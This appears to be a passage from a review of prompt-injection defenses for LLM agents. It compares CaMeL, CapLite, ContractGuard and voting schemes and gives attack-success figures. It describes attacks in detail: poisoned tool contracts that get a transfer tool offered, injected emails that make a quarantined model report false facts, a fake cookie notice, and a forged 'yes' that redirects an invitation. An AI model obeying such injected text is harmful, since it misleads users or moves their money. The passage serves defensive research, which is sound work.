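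The framework considers only leaks. Paying a thief may reveal nothing private, so the theorem does not protect the invoice payment. The framework also leaves out dishonest tools, groups of agents, errors in the plan and tools whose replies depend on the call. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary agents, which choose each action as they go, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference agent. Even for the summarizer, the theorem assumes that showing Alice the summary has no effect the attacker can see. That assumption fails if her email program loads an image from the attacker's server when it displays the summary.

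### Can the model write its own rules?

In several designs, the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces. The model writes the program in CaMeL, a list of permitted calls in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, and a plan with a checklist of details in DRIFT. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested all four on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which have at most 12 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the 15 models.

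| Defense | Models on which an attack succeeded | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 16.66% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 14 | 4.85% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 13 | 3.12% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 1.54% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 3 | 0.14% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

If a model writes a list of permitted calls that is too generous, attacks get through, whereas if it writes a faulty program, the program doesn't run and the user's task fails. CaMeL's programs failed to run in more than 15% of episodes on eight of the models, and in 68% on the worst one, which often returned no code.

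These figures would probably be better for the large models CaMeL was designed for. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of episodes without a runnable program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. But across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's ability and its failure rate.

In CapLite, the proposed design, ordinary code rather than the model decides what is allowed. Before reading any tool output, the model lists all the calls that will change something. The code then checks every recipient, amount, account and web address in those calls against the user's request, and allows a call only if each appears there exactly. Injected text therefore cannot add such a call or redirect it to a value the user did not state. Both rules matter, since 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the exact check, and 53 succeeded when the model could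 add calls after reading tool output.

Because of its restrictions, CapLite completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. For the invoice, it would have to ask the user to confirm the account number. The guarantee also doesn't cover dates, times, the wording of messages, or the agent's final answer.

### Trust moves to the tool descriptions

Hiding text from the model doesn't help if an attacker can change the information that the software relies on. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) shows this for a defense that hides dangerous tools unless the task requires them and the user has authorized them. An agent cannot call a hidden tool even if it follows every injected instruction. But the defense takes each tool's requirements, effects and risk level from a declaration called a contract.

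Suppose the task is to summarize an email, and an attacker edits the contract of a money-transfer tool. Marking the tool as low-risk achieves nothing, because the tool still doesn't help produce a summary. But if the attacker also falsely writes that the tool produces the summary in a single step and needs no preparation, the defense treats it as the shortest route and offers it to the agent.

Their remedy, ContractGuard, checks who signed each contract, compares it with a trusted copy, and discards any effect that a tool's contract doesn't declare. In a simplified model of the system, they tried every change available to the attacker, and none succeeded with all three checks on. The result depends on the trusted copy being correct, which the checks can't show. As with signed memory, they can show only that nobody has altered a contract.

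FIDES and CapLite similarly assume that the tools' descriptions are accurate. CapLite decides whether a tool only reads data by looking at the first verbs in its name and description. A tool described as "getting" a report would pass as read-only even if it also deleted files. The assumption is reasonable for a company's own tools but weak for a public collection where anyone can publish.

### The right plan with the wrong facts

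*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two properties that help explain what these designs leave exposed. An agent has control-flow integrity if it takes only actions from the plan that the user authorized. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot determine which branch of that plan it follows or fill in critical details. A fixed program provides control-flow integrity, but data-flow integrity needs additional rules, which block legitimate data along with false data.

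The simplest remaining attack is a false summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. It could also tell the model to falsely report that a meeting has been canceled. The agent does only what it was asked to do, but the user may miss the meeting. Jacob and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not prevent misinformation.

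False values can also lead to wrong actions. Nikolić and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent asks a quarantined model whether each one is "dotfiles" and stops at the first "yes". If an attacker controls an earlier project on the list and gets the model to answer "yes" for it, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. Asking about every project and treating more than one "yes" as a warning would catch this attack if the right project is also on the list.

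*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows the same weakness in agents that work from screenshots. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent then clicks it as planned and ends up on the attacker's site.

Restricted answers at least make it easier to check for such damage in advance. If a program depends on untrusted text only through three yes-or-no answers, it can take at most eight paths, and a developer can make sure none of them does anything harmful. An account number has too many possible values for a developer to check each one.

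*APEX* (2026) points out that other tasks don't fit the separation at all, because their plan depends on untrusted data that the deciding component isn't allowed to see. In AgentDojo, for example, the user wants the agent to follow the landlord's notices. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested 60 tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it goes and some third-party instructions are helpful. Agents protected by CaMeL, DRIFT or a defense that selects the agent's tools at the start each completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent.

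### Voting on the values

Separation and voting can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Separation prevents planted text from adding actions, but the text can still corrupt any value extracted from it. Voting limits the influence of a few corrupted sources but is hard to apply to whole agents. A quarantined model has no tools and can return simple values, so a defender can safely run it once per source and compare the results.

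The shopping agent by Jacob and colleagues already does this. The quarantined model scores each review separately, and the privileged model receives only the median score. The paper gives no certificate for the median, but one is easy to derive. Suppose seven honest reviews receive the scores 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9, and an attacker adds two more reviews. The median of all nine scores is 7 if both new scores are very low and 8 if both are very high, so the attacker cannot move it outside that range, whatever the two reviews contain. If one model scored all nine reviews together, a single injection could change every score.

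For facts and payment details, the software can apply the stricter rule that Pandey and colleagues use, which requires separate sources to agree. For example, it could compare the price in a purchase order, a contract and a supplier's catalog. A news report could include only claims that enough articles support, much as RobustRAG keeps only keywords that appear in enough answers. If the attacker controls more sources than expected, the rule may accept a wrong value, but the fixed plan still prevents new actions.

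The combination still works only if the number of corrupted sources is limited, a condition that separation alone does not need. An attacker with five fake reviews against four honest ones could choose the median, and fake reviews are easy to produce. Voting also cannot confirm the account number in the invoice or protect the summary of a single email, because each has only one source.
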